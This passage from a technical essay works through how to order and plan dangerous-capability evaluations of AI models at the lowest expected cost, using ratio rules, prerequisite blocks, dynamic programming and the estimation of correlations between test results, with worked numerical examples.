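With three levels, the guarantee fails. Their counterexample is a baby who likes food that is sweet, or that contains milk and either fruit or cereal. Each test costs 1, and the probabilities are 0.3 for sweet, 0.8 for milk, 0.2 for fruit and 0.7 for cereal. The depth-first plan tests for sweetness, milk, cereal and fruit in that order, at an expected cost of 2.428. A better plan tests for cereal first. If there is cereal, the plan tests for milk next, because milk has an 80% chance of settling the question. If there is no cereal, milk matters only if there is fruit, which is unlikely,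 so the plan tests for sweetness next. This lowers the expected cost to 2.392. No fixed order can reproduce this plan, because it tests for milk before sweetness in one case and after it in the other.

The loss in that example is 1.5%, but it can be much larger. With n tests of equal cost, a plan that stops once the answer is known can cost at most n times as much as the best one. Greiner and colleagues show that for some deep rules, even the best depth-first plan comes close to that limit, costing n^(1−ε) times as much as the optimum for arbitrarily small ε. A well-chosen fixed order may do much better than a depth-first one, but for other rules the best fixed order still costs almost n^(1/3) times as much as the best adaptive plan.

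Depth-first order can fail to be optimal even when the rule has a regular structure. *Non-Depth-First Search against Independent Distributions on an AND-OR Tree* (2017) reports a three-level rule with two branches at every fork, and so eight tests, for which no depth-first plan is optimal. Depth-first order is still optimal for three-level rules if all the tests have the same cost and probability, as Işık (2013) notes. According to Ünlüyurt, one published study on defending a system against attack claimed that a depth-first algorithm was optimal for rules of any depth, which is false.

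Nobody knows whether a fast exact method exists for deeper rules, and Happach and colleagues list this as an open question for adaptive plans. For fixed orders, they give an algorithm that finds an order costing at most eight times as much as the best one. That guarantee is loose, so for a suite of ordinary size it makes more sense to have a computer search for the exact answer. *Finding optimal satisficing strategies for and-or trees*, a later and fuller treatment of the fussy-eater problem, gives a method that takes about d² × (r + 1)^d steps, where d is the number of innermost groups and r is the size of the largest. For three groups of up to five tests, that is about 2,000 steps, which is trivial for a computer.

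If one test counts towards two routes to danger, neither this method nor the two-level theorem applies. *Cost-Optimal Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation* (Zong, Lehtonen and Rintanen, 2026) gives an exact search that handles any combination of AND, OR and NOT, including those where a test appears more than once. The search tries each possible next test, stores the answers to smaller problems, and abandons a plan once it costs more than one already found. The paper also proves that the general problem is at least as hard as counting the ways to make a logical formula true, so the running time can grow very quickly as tests are added.

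### When every test has to run

When no test can be skipped, the planner's aim is to bring the important findings forward. Suppose the tests run one after another, test i takes dᵢ days, and its result arrives on day Tᵢ. Give each test a weight wᵢ for how much it matters to have the result a day sooner. The planner then wants the order that minimises

w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + … + wₙTₙ

The solution, which Smith published in 1956, is to run the tests in increasing order of dᵢ/wᵢ. The proof again works by swapping neighbouring tests. Putting i before j delays j's result by dᵢ days, a weighted delay of wⱼdᵢ, while the opposite order gives a weighted delay of wᵢdⱼ. So i should go first when dᵢ/wᵢ is the smaller ratio. Agnetis and colleagues point out the close link with search theory. Finding a single object hidden in one of several places at the lowest expected cost is the same mathematical problem, with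 probabilities as the weights and search costs as the durations.

Smith's rule works for any positive weights, so the planner has to choose them. One sensible choice is w = p × s, where p is the trigger probability and s is the severity, measured as the harm done by each day that the developer remains unaware of a trigger. If A takes 1 day, B takes 5, C takes 6 and D takes 15, and all triggers are equally severe, the ratios of days to trigger probability are 20 for A, 12.5 for B, 30 for C and 50 for D, so the order is B, A, C, D. If the results are independent, this order also minimizes the expected time until the first trigger, or until the end of the suite if there is none, because it is the ratio rule with days as the costs.

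Severity can change the order. If a day's delay in discovering a biological danger does five times as much harm as a day's delay in the other areas, the ratio for D, the uplift trial, falls from 50 to 10, and the trial moves from last place to first. Its result then arrives on day 15 instead of day 27. The other three results arrive 15 days later, but the weighted total falls from 45.2 to 36.95. The trial's move to first place happens at a severity of 4, where D's ratio equals B's.

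The planner can use Smith's rule for a fixed order even if the results are correlated. No result cancels another test, so each test's expected contribution depends only on its own trigger probability and the day it finishes. Correlation is useful only if the evaluators are willing to reorder the remaining tests as results come in.

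## Ordering tests when some must come first

The best order for the four-test suite starts with B, the cyber range. But if the evaluators need the results of A, the short cyber skills test, to set up the range, they have to run A before B. This rules out 12 of the 24 possible orders, including the best one.

An obvious way to adapt the ratio rule is to consider only the tests that can start now and run the one with the lowest ratio of cost to trigger probability. At the beginning those are A (80), C (60) and D (200). B has the lowest ratio of all, 25, but it can't start yet. The evaluators would therefore run C, then A, then B, then D, at an expected cost of

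12 + 0.80 × 4 + 0.76 × 10 + 0.456 × 60 = 50.16

Starting with A and going straight on to B is cheaper:

4 + 0.95 × 10 + 0.57 × 12 + 0.456 × 60 = 47.70

Test A is a weak test, but finishing it lets the evaluators start the test with the best ratio in the suite. A's own ratio doesn't include that benefit.

The mistake raises the expected cost by only 5% here, but it can raise it much more. *Sequential testing of n-out-of-n systems* (Rostami, Creemers and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four tests under an AND rule. One test costs 1 and has a 90% chance of settling the decision, but it can only run after a test that costs 5 and has a 10% chance. The other two tests cost 8 and 40, with chances of 50% and 10%. Picking the best available test each time starts with the one that costs 8, for an expected cost of 12.75. The best plan starts with the test that costs 5 and then runs the one that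 costs 1, for an expected cost of 8.42.

This method works worst for safety checks. A check of the isolated test environment has a trigger probability of zero, so its ratio of cost to trigger probability is infinite and it always comes last among the available tests. Suppose B depends on such a check instead of on A, and the check also costs 4. The evaluators would run C and the uplift trial (D) before the check, at an expected cost of 67.84. Starting with the check and then B lowers the expected cost to 50.00.

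### Joining tests into blocks

The solution is to treat A and B as a single item, a block, which the evaluators run without a break unless A gives a trigger. A block has an expected cost and a trigger probability like any other test:

expected cost = 4 + 0.95 × 10 = 13.5

trigger probability = 1 − 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.43

ratio = 13.5 / 0.43 = 31.4

The block's ratio is lower than C's 60 and D's 200, so the block goes first and the order is A, B, C, D. The proof by swapping neighbours still works because it uses only the expected cost and trigger probability of the two items swapped, and either item can be a block.

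No other test should come between A and B. Suppose a test X does, and X is free to move. If X's ratio is at least as high as B's, moving B ahead of X doesn't raise the expected cost. If X's ratio is lower than B's, it is also lower than A's, so moving X ahead of A doesn't raise the expected cost either. Both moves put A and B next to each other. This argument assumes that B has a lower ratio than A. If A had the lower ratio, the ordinary ratio rule would already put A before B, and the planner wouldn't need a block.

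Both moves improve the order A, C, B, D, which costs 50.36. Moving B ahead of C lowers the cost to 47.70, while moving C ahead of A instead lowers it to 50.16. The planner can use the block's ratio to determine which of the two improved orders is better and how sensitive that result is to the estimates. The block stays ahead of C as long as A costs less than 16.3 units, about four times the estimate.

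In a longer chain, the planner has to decide where the block ends. Suppose B is followed by E, a hardened version of the cyber range that costs 20 and has a 20% chance of a trigger. The planner calculates the ratio for every possible opening section of the chain:

| Opening section | Expected cost | Trigger probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.05 | 80 |
| A, B | 13.5 | 0.43 | 31.4 |
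| A, B, E | 24.9 | 0.544 | 45.8 |

The section with the lowest ratio becomes the block, so A and B stay together and E is separate, with a ratio of 100. The full order is A, B, C, E, D. If E cost 6 and had a 50% chance of a trigger, the ratio for A, B and E together would fall to 23.7 and E would join the block. The planner should check every section, because stopping at a weak test in the middle of a chain can mean missing a strong one after it.

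### Which prerequisite graphs have a fast solution

With several separate chains, the planner finds the best opening section of each, runs the one with the lowest ratio, removes it from its chain and repeats. Trees, in which a test may be a prerequisite for several others but has at most one direct prerequisite itself, are only slightly harder. Ünlüyurt credits Garey's *Optimal task sequencing with precedence constraints* (1973) with an early efficient method for trees under an AND rule, based on conditions for running two tests consecutively and for deleting an arrow from the graph. Rostami and colleagues note that any method for an AND rule also works for an OR rule once the planner swaps the probabilities of the two results.

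A simple procedure for trees starts with the test that has the lowest ratio in the whole graph. If that test has no prerequisite, it goes first. If it has one, the planner joins the test and its prerequisite into a block, because any test between them would have a ratio at least as high as the lowest-ratio test and could run after it without raising the cost. The planner then looks for the lowest ratio again, counting the block as one test. In the suite, B has the lowest ratio and joins A. The block then has the lowest ratio and no prerequisite, so it goes first, followed by C and D.

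Series-parallel graphs also allow a test to have several prerequisites. A planner builds such a graph from single tests by combining groups two at a time, either with no prerequisites between the two groups or with every test in the first required to finish before any test in the second begins. *Sequencing with Series-Parallel Precedence Constraints* (Monma and Sidney, 1979) gives an efficient method for these graphs that can be used to find a fault at the lowest expected cost, which is the ordering problem for an AND rule. The method requires a way to rank whole sequences of tests as well as single tests, which the block ratio provides.

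Lawler (1975), in *Optimal Sequencing of Jobs Subject to Series Parallel Precedence Constraints*, explains how to build the blocks when every job has to run, the problem that Smith's rule solves without prerequisites. When neither of two groups has to precede the other, the planner puts all their blocks into one list and sorts it by ratio. When one group must come first, the planner compares its last block with the first block of the later group and merges the two if their ratios are in the wrong order. The planner then merges the new block with any neighbour that is still out of order, until the whole list is sorted. Once the planner knows how the graph breaks down into groups, the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of jobs.

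Lawler's method applies directly to a suite in which no result cancels another test. A block's ratio is then its total days divided by its total weight. With the durations used earlier and equal severity, A and B together take 6 days and have a weight of 0.45, for a ratio of 13.3. C's ratio is 30 and D's is 50, so the order is again A, B, C, D. Because A must come before B, B's result arrives on day 6 instead of day 5, and A's arrives on day 1 instead of day 6.

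Four tests are enough to make a graph that isn't series-parallel. Suppose an isolation check must precede both a cyber range and a browser attack, and the browser attack also needs a newly assembled set of software flaws. The cyber range doesn't need the flaws, so the four tests can't be divided into series and parallel groups. The remaining cost of preparing for the browser attack depends on whether the evaluators have already done the isolation check for the cyber range. In a large graph with many shared prerequisites, the number of possible blocks can grow exponentially.

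Berend, Brafman and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal ordering of independent tests with precedence constraints*, prove that the problem is NP-hard for general graphs. So no known method is both exact and fast for every large graph, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Agnetis and colleagues trace the hardness result to 1982.

### Suites of ten or twenty tests

A planner can solve a small suite exactly even though the problem is NP-hard, because NP-hardness describes how the work grows as the number of tests increases without limit. Checking every order is feasible for ten tests, which have about 3.6 million orders, but not for twenty, which have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The best way to finish a suite depends only on which tests remain, so a planner can avoid most of this work by finding the best order once for each set of remaining tests. Twenty tests have at most 1,048,576 such sets,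 and prerequisites rule out some of them.

For an OR rule, let G(R) be the lowest expected cost of finishing when the tests in R remain and there has been no trigger. Then

G(R) = the smallest value of cᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) × G(R without i)

where i can be any test in R whose prerequisites are complete, and G is zero when no tests remain. A computer starts with the smallest sets and works up to the full suite. For the four-test suite, the last step compares starting with A, C or D, at expected costs of 47.70, 50.16 and 74.24. The method is old: *Dynamic Programming Solution of Sequencing Problems with Precedence Constraints* (1978) showed how to list only the sets that respect the prerequisites and store a result for each one compactly.

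Rostami and colleagues tried an improved version on 1,080 randomly generated problems with 10 to 120 tests. On an ordinary laptop with a two-hour limit, it solved all but one. For 10 and 20 tests, the average time rounded to 0.00 seconds. Problems in the hardest group, which had 120 tests and relatively few prerequisites, took about 15 minutes on average. Even in that group, prerequisites linked 40% of all pairs of tests, directly or through other tests. A real suite may have fewer links and so more sets to examine, but twenty tests never have more than about a million sets.

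Much of the speed came from adding arrows. Rostami and colleagues prove several conditions under which one test can safely go before another, so the computer can ignore every order that puts them the other way round. The simplest condition compares two groups: test A with any prerequisites that test B doesn't share, and test B with any tests that depend on it alone. If every ratio in the first group is at most as high as every ratio in the second, A can go before B.

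In the four-test suite, this condition puts A, B and C before D, because D has the highest ratio (200) and nothing depends on it. The condition doesn't determine whether C goes before the block, since C's ratio lies between B's and A's. That leaves three orders, which a planner can compare by hand: A, B, C, D at 47.70; C, A, B, D at 50.16; and A, C, B, D at 50.36.

The same recursion can handle other kinds of prerequisites. For example, evaluators might be able to set up the cyber range from the results of either of two earlier tests. Happach and colleagues study such "OR-precedence constraints" in scheduling, where an item can start once any one of its predecessors is complete. To handle them, the planner only has to change the recursion's condition for when a test may start. A policy that requires two triggers takes a little more work, because the computer has to record how many triggers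 have occurred as well as which tests remain.

When a suite is too large to find the best order exactly, planners can use an approximation method from Happach and colleagues. It repeatedly chooses the set of tests that adds the most probability of a decisive result per unit of total cost. If the planner can find the best set at each step, which can be difficult, the resulting plan costs at most four times as much as the best one.

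### The price of a prerequisite

A planner can measure how much a prerequisite adds to the expected cost by finding the best order with and without it. Requiring A before B raises the lowest expected cost from 46.48 to 47.70 units per model, an increase of 1.22. Other prerequisites in the same suite would add very different amounts.

| Prerequisite | Best order | Expected cost | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
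| None | B, C, A, D | 46.48 | 0 |
| B before D | B, C, A, D | 46.48 | 0 |
| A before B | A, B, C, D | 47.70 | 1.22 |
| C before B | C, B, A, D | 49.28 | 2.80 |
| A and C before B | C, A, B, D | 50.16 | 3.68 |
| D before B | C, A, D, B | 66.12 | 19.64 |

A prerequisite that the best order already satisfies adds no cost, so planners don't need to debate whether it is necessary. Making the cyber range wait for the uplift trial is very expensive, because the evaluators then usually pay for D before they have tried B. The costs of separate prerequisites also can't simply be summed. Requiring A before B adds 1.22 when it is the only prerequisite, but if B must also wait for C, dropping the requirement for A saves only 0.88. Planners considering removing several prerequisites should therefore find the best order again for each combination.

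Whether an arrow changes the best order also depends on the decision rule. Under an AND rule, the best order for the suite is A, C, B, D, which already puts A before B, so the same arrow does not change it.

Once the planner has priced a prerequisite, the next step is to check whether it is real. Some prerequisites exist only because the team ran the tests in that order last time, or because one department wants to finish its report before another begins. If nothing in the later test depends on the earlier one, the planner can remove the prerequisite and save its full price. If the later test does use the earlier one's results, the evaluators may be able to get the same information another way. If a new method of setting up the cyber range cost 30 units to develop, it would take 25 models to recover that cost at a price of 1.22 units per model, but only two at a price of 19.64.

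Safety prerequisites need a different comparison, because removing one makes an accident more likely. Rostami and colleagues give the example of drug development, where animal tests come before human ones and nobody would reverse them to lower the expected cost of testing. The isolation check before the cyber range raises the cost of testing by 4 units, from 46.00 to 50.00. If a serious incident would cost 400 units, the check is worth including if it lowers the probability of one by more than one percentage point.

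All these cost calculations assume that the results of A and B are independent. If they are correlated, A's result also helps the evaluators decide whether B is still worth running next, so the prerequisite may cost less than calculated.

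## Estimating how test results are correlated

A trigger on the short cyber test (A) makes a trigger on the cyber range (B) more likely, and a planner needs to know by how much. The usual measure is a correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two tests rank models in the same order, 0 when the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Most published correlations come from general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and similar abilities, because hundreds of models have scores on the same benchmarks.

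### How closely general benchmarks agree

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from a public leaderboard. Factor analysis is a way to find a few hidden quantities that would explain why scores rise and fall together. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and each benchmark's loading, which is its correlation with that factor, was above 0.76. If one factor explains everything that two tests share, their correlation is the product of their loadings, so any two of these benchmarks should correlate at about 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58 or higher.

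Other studies also report high average correlations. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports a mean correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests, higher than the 0.55 to 0.60 typical of the verbal parts of a human intelligence test. According to the paper, the benchmarks may have been unusually similar to one another, which would inflate the result. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a mean of 0.79 across twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations, with every pair of benchmarks positively correlated. Zhu's scores come from the same leaderboard as those of Haznitrama and colleagues, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

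A high average correlation can hide pairs of tests that barely correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.82 across eight benchmarks, but only 0.04 between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge. Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between a picture-puzzle test and the average of eleven general benchmarks. Both low correlations are based on few models and could be partly due to chance.

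Krakauer also suggests that the correlation is weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, the mean correlation was 0.90 for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 0.43 for four models released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to establish a decline, and the average correlation is still high in Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026.

Whether one general score appears to be enough also depends on how researchers test it. Zhu asked whether four benchmarks of paid professional work measure something separate from general ability, and found no separate factor for them in a structural test. In a predictive test, Zhu hid each of the four in turn and predicted it from the other eleven benchmarks. The plain average of the others explained 77% of the variance, and a three-factor version explained 81%. The improvement was statistically clear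 with linear methods, but the three-factor version did worse with methods based on decision trees. The structural and predictive results are compatible because a pattern can be too weak to count as a factor and still improve predictions slightly. For a planner, a single general score is a good starting point, but it misses some of the connections between tests.

### Evidence from dangerous-capability tests

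The most direct evidence comes from persuasion tests. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published methods on the same fifteen models, using the same simulated listener and the same AI judge wherever a method needed one. In one method the model tries to talk a simulated person into eating less meat, and in another it plays a con artist asking for donations. The mean correlation between the eight reliable methods was only 0.25, with an uncertainty interval from 0.00 to 0.50. Correcting for measurement noise raised it only to 0.29, and among the five frontier models it was 0.00.

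Safety training explains part of this. Claude Fable 5.1 scored zero on one method because it refused every game, so that score doesn't measure how persuasive it would have been. Excluding refused and empty attempts raised the mean correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. Some refusals are harder to detect. When asked to argue for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. In the paragraphs where it did argue as asked, it convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all models. Counting only those paragraphs raised this method's mean correlation with the others from −0.26 to 0.38.

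Safety training can lower some scores and leave others unchanged, which can hide a positive correlation between abilities or even make it look negative. A planner who wants the correlation between abilities should use versions of the models without refusal training, or only the attempts in which the model did not refuse. If the policy's triggers count refusals as failures, the planner needs the correlation between scores that count them the same way.

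Comparable figures for cyberattack, biology and autonomous research are hard to find. *PropensityBench* (2025) covers 30 dangerous capabilities in four areas, but it measures models' tendencies rather than their abilities. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compares 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, mostly about refusal and truthfulness. One factor explained 47% of the variance and three together explained 77%, so general ability seems to account for less of the variation in these scores than in ordinary benchmark scores. This may not hold for tests of hacking or laboratory knowledge, which measure something quite different from refusal.

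In published results, cyber scores rose sharply from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, while two of the biology scores hardly changed. One pair of models isn't enough to establish a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that biology and cyber scores always improve together.

### Small samples, saturation and shared formats

The simplest problem is having too few models. When two tests are unrelated, a correlation calculated from n models is typically about 1/√(n − 1) away from zero, which is 0.27 for fifteen models and 0.41 for seven. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in its data on the safety of AI agents. With seven models, two benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With eighteen models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of the random groups of seven drawn from the eighteen gave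 a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Many leaderboards also have fewer independent models than entries. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 entries on one leaderboard and point out that many are modified versions of a few base models. Counting them as independent makes correlation estimates look more precise than they are. A planner can reduce the problem by keeping one version of each base model and checking how much the correlation changes without one developer's models. When Wang and colleagues ran this check on developers, their estimate of +0.02 ranged from −0.22 to +0.39.

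A saturated test can't correlate strongly with anything, because nearly every recent model gets nearly the same score. A low correlation may mean only that the test has become too easy. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) excluded four benchmarks on which the best model was barely ahead of the median one. A planner should also exclude such tests before treating a correlation near zero as evidence that two capabilities are unrelated.

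Test results can also correlate because the tests share a format. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and examined which pairs ranked the models similarly. A shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or marking by another AI model, was about twice as strong a predictor of correlation as a shared subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they grouped formats only by whether an AI model did the marking, a shared subject no longer predicted a higher correlation. Their benchmarks all used single questions rather than long agent tasks, so the size of the effect may be different for a cyber range. A shared format could make multiple-choice tests in biology and cyberattack correlate more than the underlying skills do, and a difference in format could make a cyber question set and a cyber range correlate less.

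### Correlation across models and for one model

Correlations between AI tests are calculated across old and new, small and large models, so they partly reflect differences in general ability. Evaluators are testing one model and usually know its general ability before the dangerous-capability tests begin, so these correlations overstate how much one result will help them predict another. In the same way, shoe size correlates with reading ability across a primary school because both increase with age, but it barely helps a teacher predict how well a child reads if the teacher already knows the child is seven.

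Suppose 50 old models each have a 10% chance of passing each of two tests, and 50 new models each have a 90% chance. Within each group, the two results are independent. Across all 100 models, the expected correlation is 0.64, because a model that passes one test is probably new and will probably pass the other. If evaluators already know that a model is new, its first result doesn't help them predict its second. A planner who used 0.64 for that model would wrongly change the second test's probability after every first result.

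To find the correlation that remains after taking general ability into account, the planner can use the formula for a partial correlation. Let r be the correlation between two tests, and g₁ and g₂ their correlations with a general score. Then

remaining correlation = (r − g₁ × g₂) / √((1 − g₁²)(1 − g₂²))

Two of the persuasion methods, one that asks the model to change a listener's opinion on a subjective claim and the conversation about eating less meat, had a correlation of 0.56. Dementaviciute and colleagues measured general ability with a test of knowledge and reasoning and a test of following instructions, and the two methods correlated with it at 0.90 and 0.63. Multiplying those two correlations gives 0.567, so general ability accounts for the whole correlation between the methods, and they report that −0.01 was left.

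Controlling for general ability can also reveal a correlation. Scores on the false-claim method and the conversation about meat had a correlation of −0.11. More capable models did better in the conversation (a correlation of 0.63 with general ability) but worse on the false claims (−0.57), largely because they declined to argue for those claims. With general ability held constant, the correlation between the two tests was +0.39.

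More of the correlation remains in studies that adjust for something cruder than ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor in earlier studies is often just a proxy for model size. Krakauer adjusted for release date.

| Study | Held constant | Mean correlation before | Mean correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementaviciute and colleagues | Score on two general benchmarks | 0.25 | 0.15 |
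| Kearns, as reported by Zhu | Model size | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | about 0.87 | 0.71 |

Krakauer compares the 0.71 with 0.82, but the 0.82 appears to come from a different set of eight benchmarks. For the five benchmarks concerned, the first component explained 90% of the variance, which implies the mean correlation of 0.87 shown in the table.

Size and date are rough guides to ability, so adjusting for them leaves a lot of shared variation. The quality of the general score matters just as much. If two tests correlate at 0.79, and each correlates with the general score at 0.87, the correlation remaining after adjusting for that score is 0.14. The remaining correlation is 0.42 if each test correlates with the general score at only 0.80.

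The general score also has to come from tests other than the ones being compared. Krakauer calculated a general component from five benchmarks, removed it from the same five, and found a mean correlation of −0.24 among the remaining scores. Removing the shared average from five equally weighted tests forces the remaining scores to sum to zero, which gives a mean correlation of −0.25 even if models don't trade one ability for another. A planner who mistook this effect for a real trade-off would treat a failure on one test as a reason to expect success on the next.

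Test results usually remain somewhat correlated even after accounting for a good general score, because other unknown properties of the new model affect several tests. For example, its developer may have trained it heavily on long tasks with software tools, which would help with both hacking and autonomous research. The joint model should describe this remaining uncertainty.

### Ways to build a joint model

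Four yes-or-no tests have 16 possible combinations of results, so the planner would have to estimate 15 probabilities, and the last would follow because all 16 sum to 1. Twenty tests would require more than a million estimates. No collection of past models is large enough for that, so the planner has to make simplifying assumptions about how the results are related.

**Latent ability.** This approach assumes that one hidden ability, θ, affects every test. A common form is

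P(trigger on test i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)))

where bᵢ is the ability at which a trigger has an even chance and aᵢ is how sharply the probability rises around that point. The planner estimates a and b from past models, writes down a range of plausible abilities for the new model, and averages over that range. For any given θ the results are independent, so all the correlation comes from uncertainty about θ. Suppose two tests both have a = 2 and b = 1. If θ is equally likely to be 0 or 2, their results have a correlation of 0.58. If the evaluators can narrow θ down to 0.75 or 1.25, the correlation falls to 0.06, though each test still has a 50% chance of a trigger.

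Desai and colleagues tested whether one shared ability or a separate ability for each test better predicted individual answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate abilities improved prediction by only 0.012 for pairs of benchmarks on the same general capability, and by 0.032 for pairs on the same safety concept. One ability therefore works well for general benchmarks, but it can miss what particular tests have in common. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that two tests of knowledge remained positively correlated after accounting for general ability, probably because both depend on recalling facts.

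Adding more specific abilities alongside the general one may improve predictions. Hardy and colleagues found that a general ability plus one specific to each benchmark predicted hidden answers better than general ability alone, at 0.95 against 0.90 on the same scale. Some questions remained correlated under every structure they tried. In a dangerous-capability suite, the planner could add one ability for cyberattack and another for biology, if each area has enough tests to estimate it.

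**A Bayesian network of component skills.** The planner names the skills behind each test and gives each skill a probability. Suppose a trigger on the cyber range (B) requires two skills, working through long tasks (probability 0.5) and writing attacks (0.8). A trigger on the research tasks (C) requires the same long-task skill and a research skill (0.4). If the three skills are independent, B has a 40% chance of a trigger and C has a 20% chance, as in the four-test suite.

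Now suppose B gives no trigger. The model either can't work through long tasks or can't write attacks, and the probability that it can work through long tasks falls from 0.5 to

0.5 × 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.167

C's trigger probability therefore falls from 20% to 0.167 × 0.4, or about 7%. If B does trigger, C's probability rises to 40%.

The network shows why two tests are related and can include relations that a single general ability would not account for. Its arrows run from skills to results and do not represent the order in which tests can run. However, evaluators rarely observe a skill directly, so most of the probabilities have to come from expert judgement. The example also assumes that a model without the skill can never give a trigger, which is too strict if there is another way to complete the task.

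**A table of scenarios from past models.** Past models usually produced too few triggers for the planner to count how often two occurred together, but the planner can use past forecasting errors instead. Suppose the new model is forecast to score 57 on B, where the threshold is 60, and 44 on C, where the threshold is 50. For each of five earlier models, the planner subtracts the scores its general ability would have predicted from its actual scores, then adds those errors to the new forecasts.

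| Earlier model | Error on B | Error on C | Scenario for B | Scenario for C | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | +7 | 65 | 51 | B and C |
| 2 | +5 | −2 | 62 | 42 | B |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | 56 | 45 | None |
| 4 | −4 | −5 | 53 | 39 | None |
| 5 | −8 | −1 | 49 | 43 | None |

In these invented figures, B gives a trigger in two of the five scenarios and C in one, so their probabilities are again 40% and 20%. The errors are what general ability failed to predict, so any correlation between them is the kind the planner needs. But five models are far too few to conclude that C can give a trigger only when B does, as in the table. The method also assumes that the new model's errors will be like those of its predecessors.

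For most suites, a latent ability is the best starting point because it needs the fewest estimates. Adding a named skill makes sense when experts can explain why two particular tests depend on it. Even a short table of past errors is useful for checking whether either method gives a plausible correlation.

### A strong/weak model for the four-test suite

The simplest latent-ability model has two levels. Suppose the model under test is either strong or weak, with a probability of one half each, and the four results are independent given its type. The evaluators already know the model's general benchmark scores, so "strong" means that it is better at dangerous tasks than those scores would suggest. All the numbers are invented.

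| Test | Trigger probability if strong | Trigger probability if weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short cyber skills test | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B: cyber range | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| C: autonomous research tasks | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| D: human uplift trial in biology | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The averages equal the single-test probabilities used so far, so any change in the best order will come from the correlation alone. The results of B and C depend heavily on the model's type, while D's result depends on it much less because D is a biology trial and its result also depends on the human participants.

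If B gives no trigger, the probability that the model is strong falls from 50% to

0.5 × 0.30 / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 25%

C's trigger probability is then 0.25 × 0.38 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.11, down from 0.20. D's falls less, from 0.30 to 0.25. The chance that the whole suite gives no trigger rises from about 32% to 40%, because triggers tend to occur in the same models. The evaluators will therefore run the full suite more often than if the results were independent.

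The strongest correlation in the strong/weak model is 0.28, between B and C. This isn't directly comparable with the higher averages of 0.7 or 0.8 across past models, because the strong/weak model describes the correlation that remains once general ability is known. Correlations between yes-or-no results are also usually lower than those between the underlying scores, especially when a trigger is rare. For example, the correlation between A and B could not exceed 0.28 even if every trigger on A came with a trigger on B.

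If a weak model has zero probability of triggering A, a single trigger on A would prove that the model is strong, and no later result could change that. In a real plan, a probability of 0.01 would be safer unless the evaluators are certain that a weak model can't reach the threshold.

With two levels, a suite of n tests needs only 2n + 1 probabilities, which is 9 for four tests and 41 for twenty. The planner can also weaken the correlation without changing the averages by moving each test's probabilities in the two columns closer together. Halving the gap gives 0.55 and 0.25 for B, and 0.29 and 0.11 for C. If B does not trigger, C's probability then falls to about 0.18 instead of 0.11.

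## Ordering correlated tests

When results are correlated, a test that gives no trigger changes the trigger probabilities of the remaining tests, so the ratios calculated at the start go out of date. The conditional ratio rule recalculates them after each result:

conditional ratio = cost ÷ probability of a decisive result, given the results so far

1. Calculate the conditional ratio of every test that hasn't run.
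2. Run the test with the lowest ratio.
3. If the result is decisive, stop. Otherwise, update the joint model.
4. Go back to step 1.

If the results are independent, the updates change nothing and the order is the same as under the ordinary ratio rule.

### Ten scenarios and three tests

Suppose the joint model is a table of ten equally likely scenarios, and the suite applies an OR rule to three tests that cost 4 each.

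| Test | Scenarios with a trigger | Ratio at the start | Ratio after no trigger on P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 | |
| Q | 1, 2, 3 | 13.3 | No trigger possible |
| R | 5, 6 | 20 | 12 |

The ordinary ratio rule gives the order P, Q, R. But Q triggers only in scenarios where P has already triggered, so it never settles anything, and the expected cost is

4 + 0.60 × 4 + 0.60 × 4 = 8.8

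Under the conditional rule, P also goes first. If it gives no trigger, only scenarios 5 to 10 remain. R triggers in two of those six and Q in none, so R goes next. The order P, R, Q costs

4 + 0.60 × 4 + 0.40 × 4 = 8.0

Dropping Q altogether lowers the cost to 6.4.

The loss from ignoring correlation can be much larger. *Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters* (Babu, Motwani and colleagues, 2004) gives an example that also applies to a suite of twenty tests with equal costs. Nineteen of the tests trigger in the same 51% of scenarios, and the twentieth triggers in the other 49%. The ordinary ratio rule puts the twentieth test last because 49% is less than 51%, so evaluators run 10.3 tests on average. The conditional rule puts it second, which reduces the average to 1.49.

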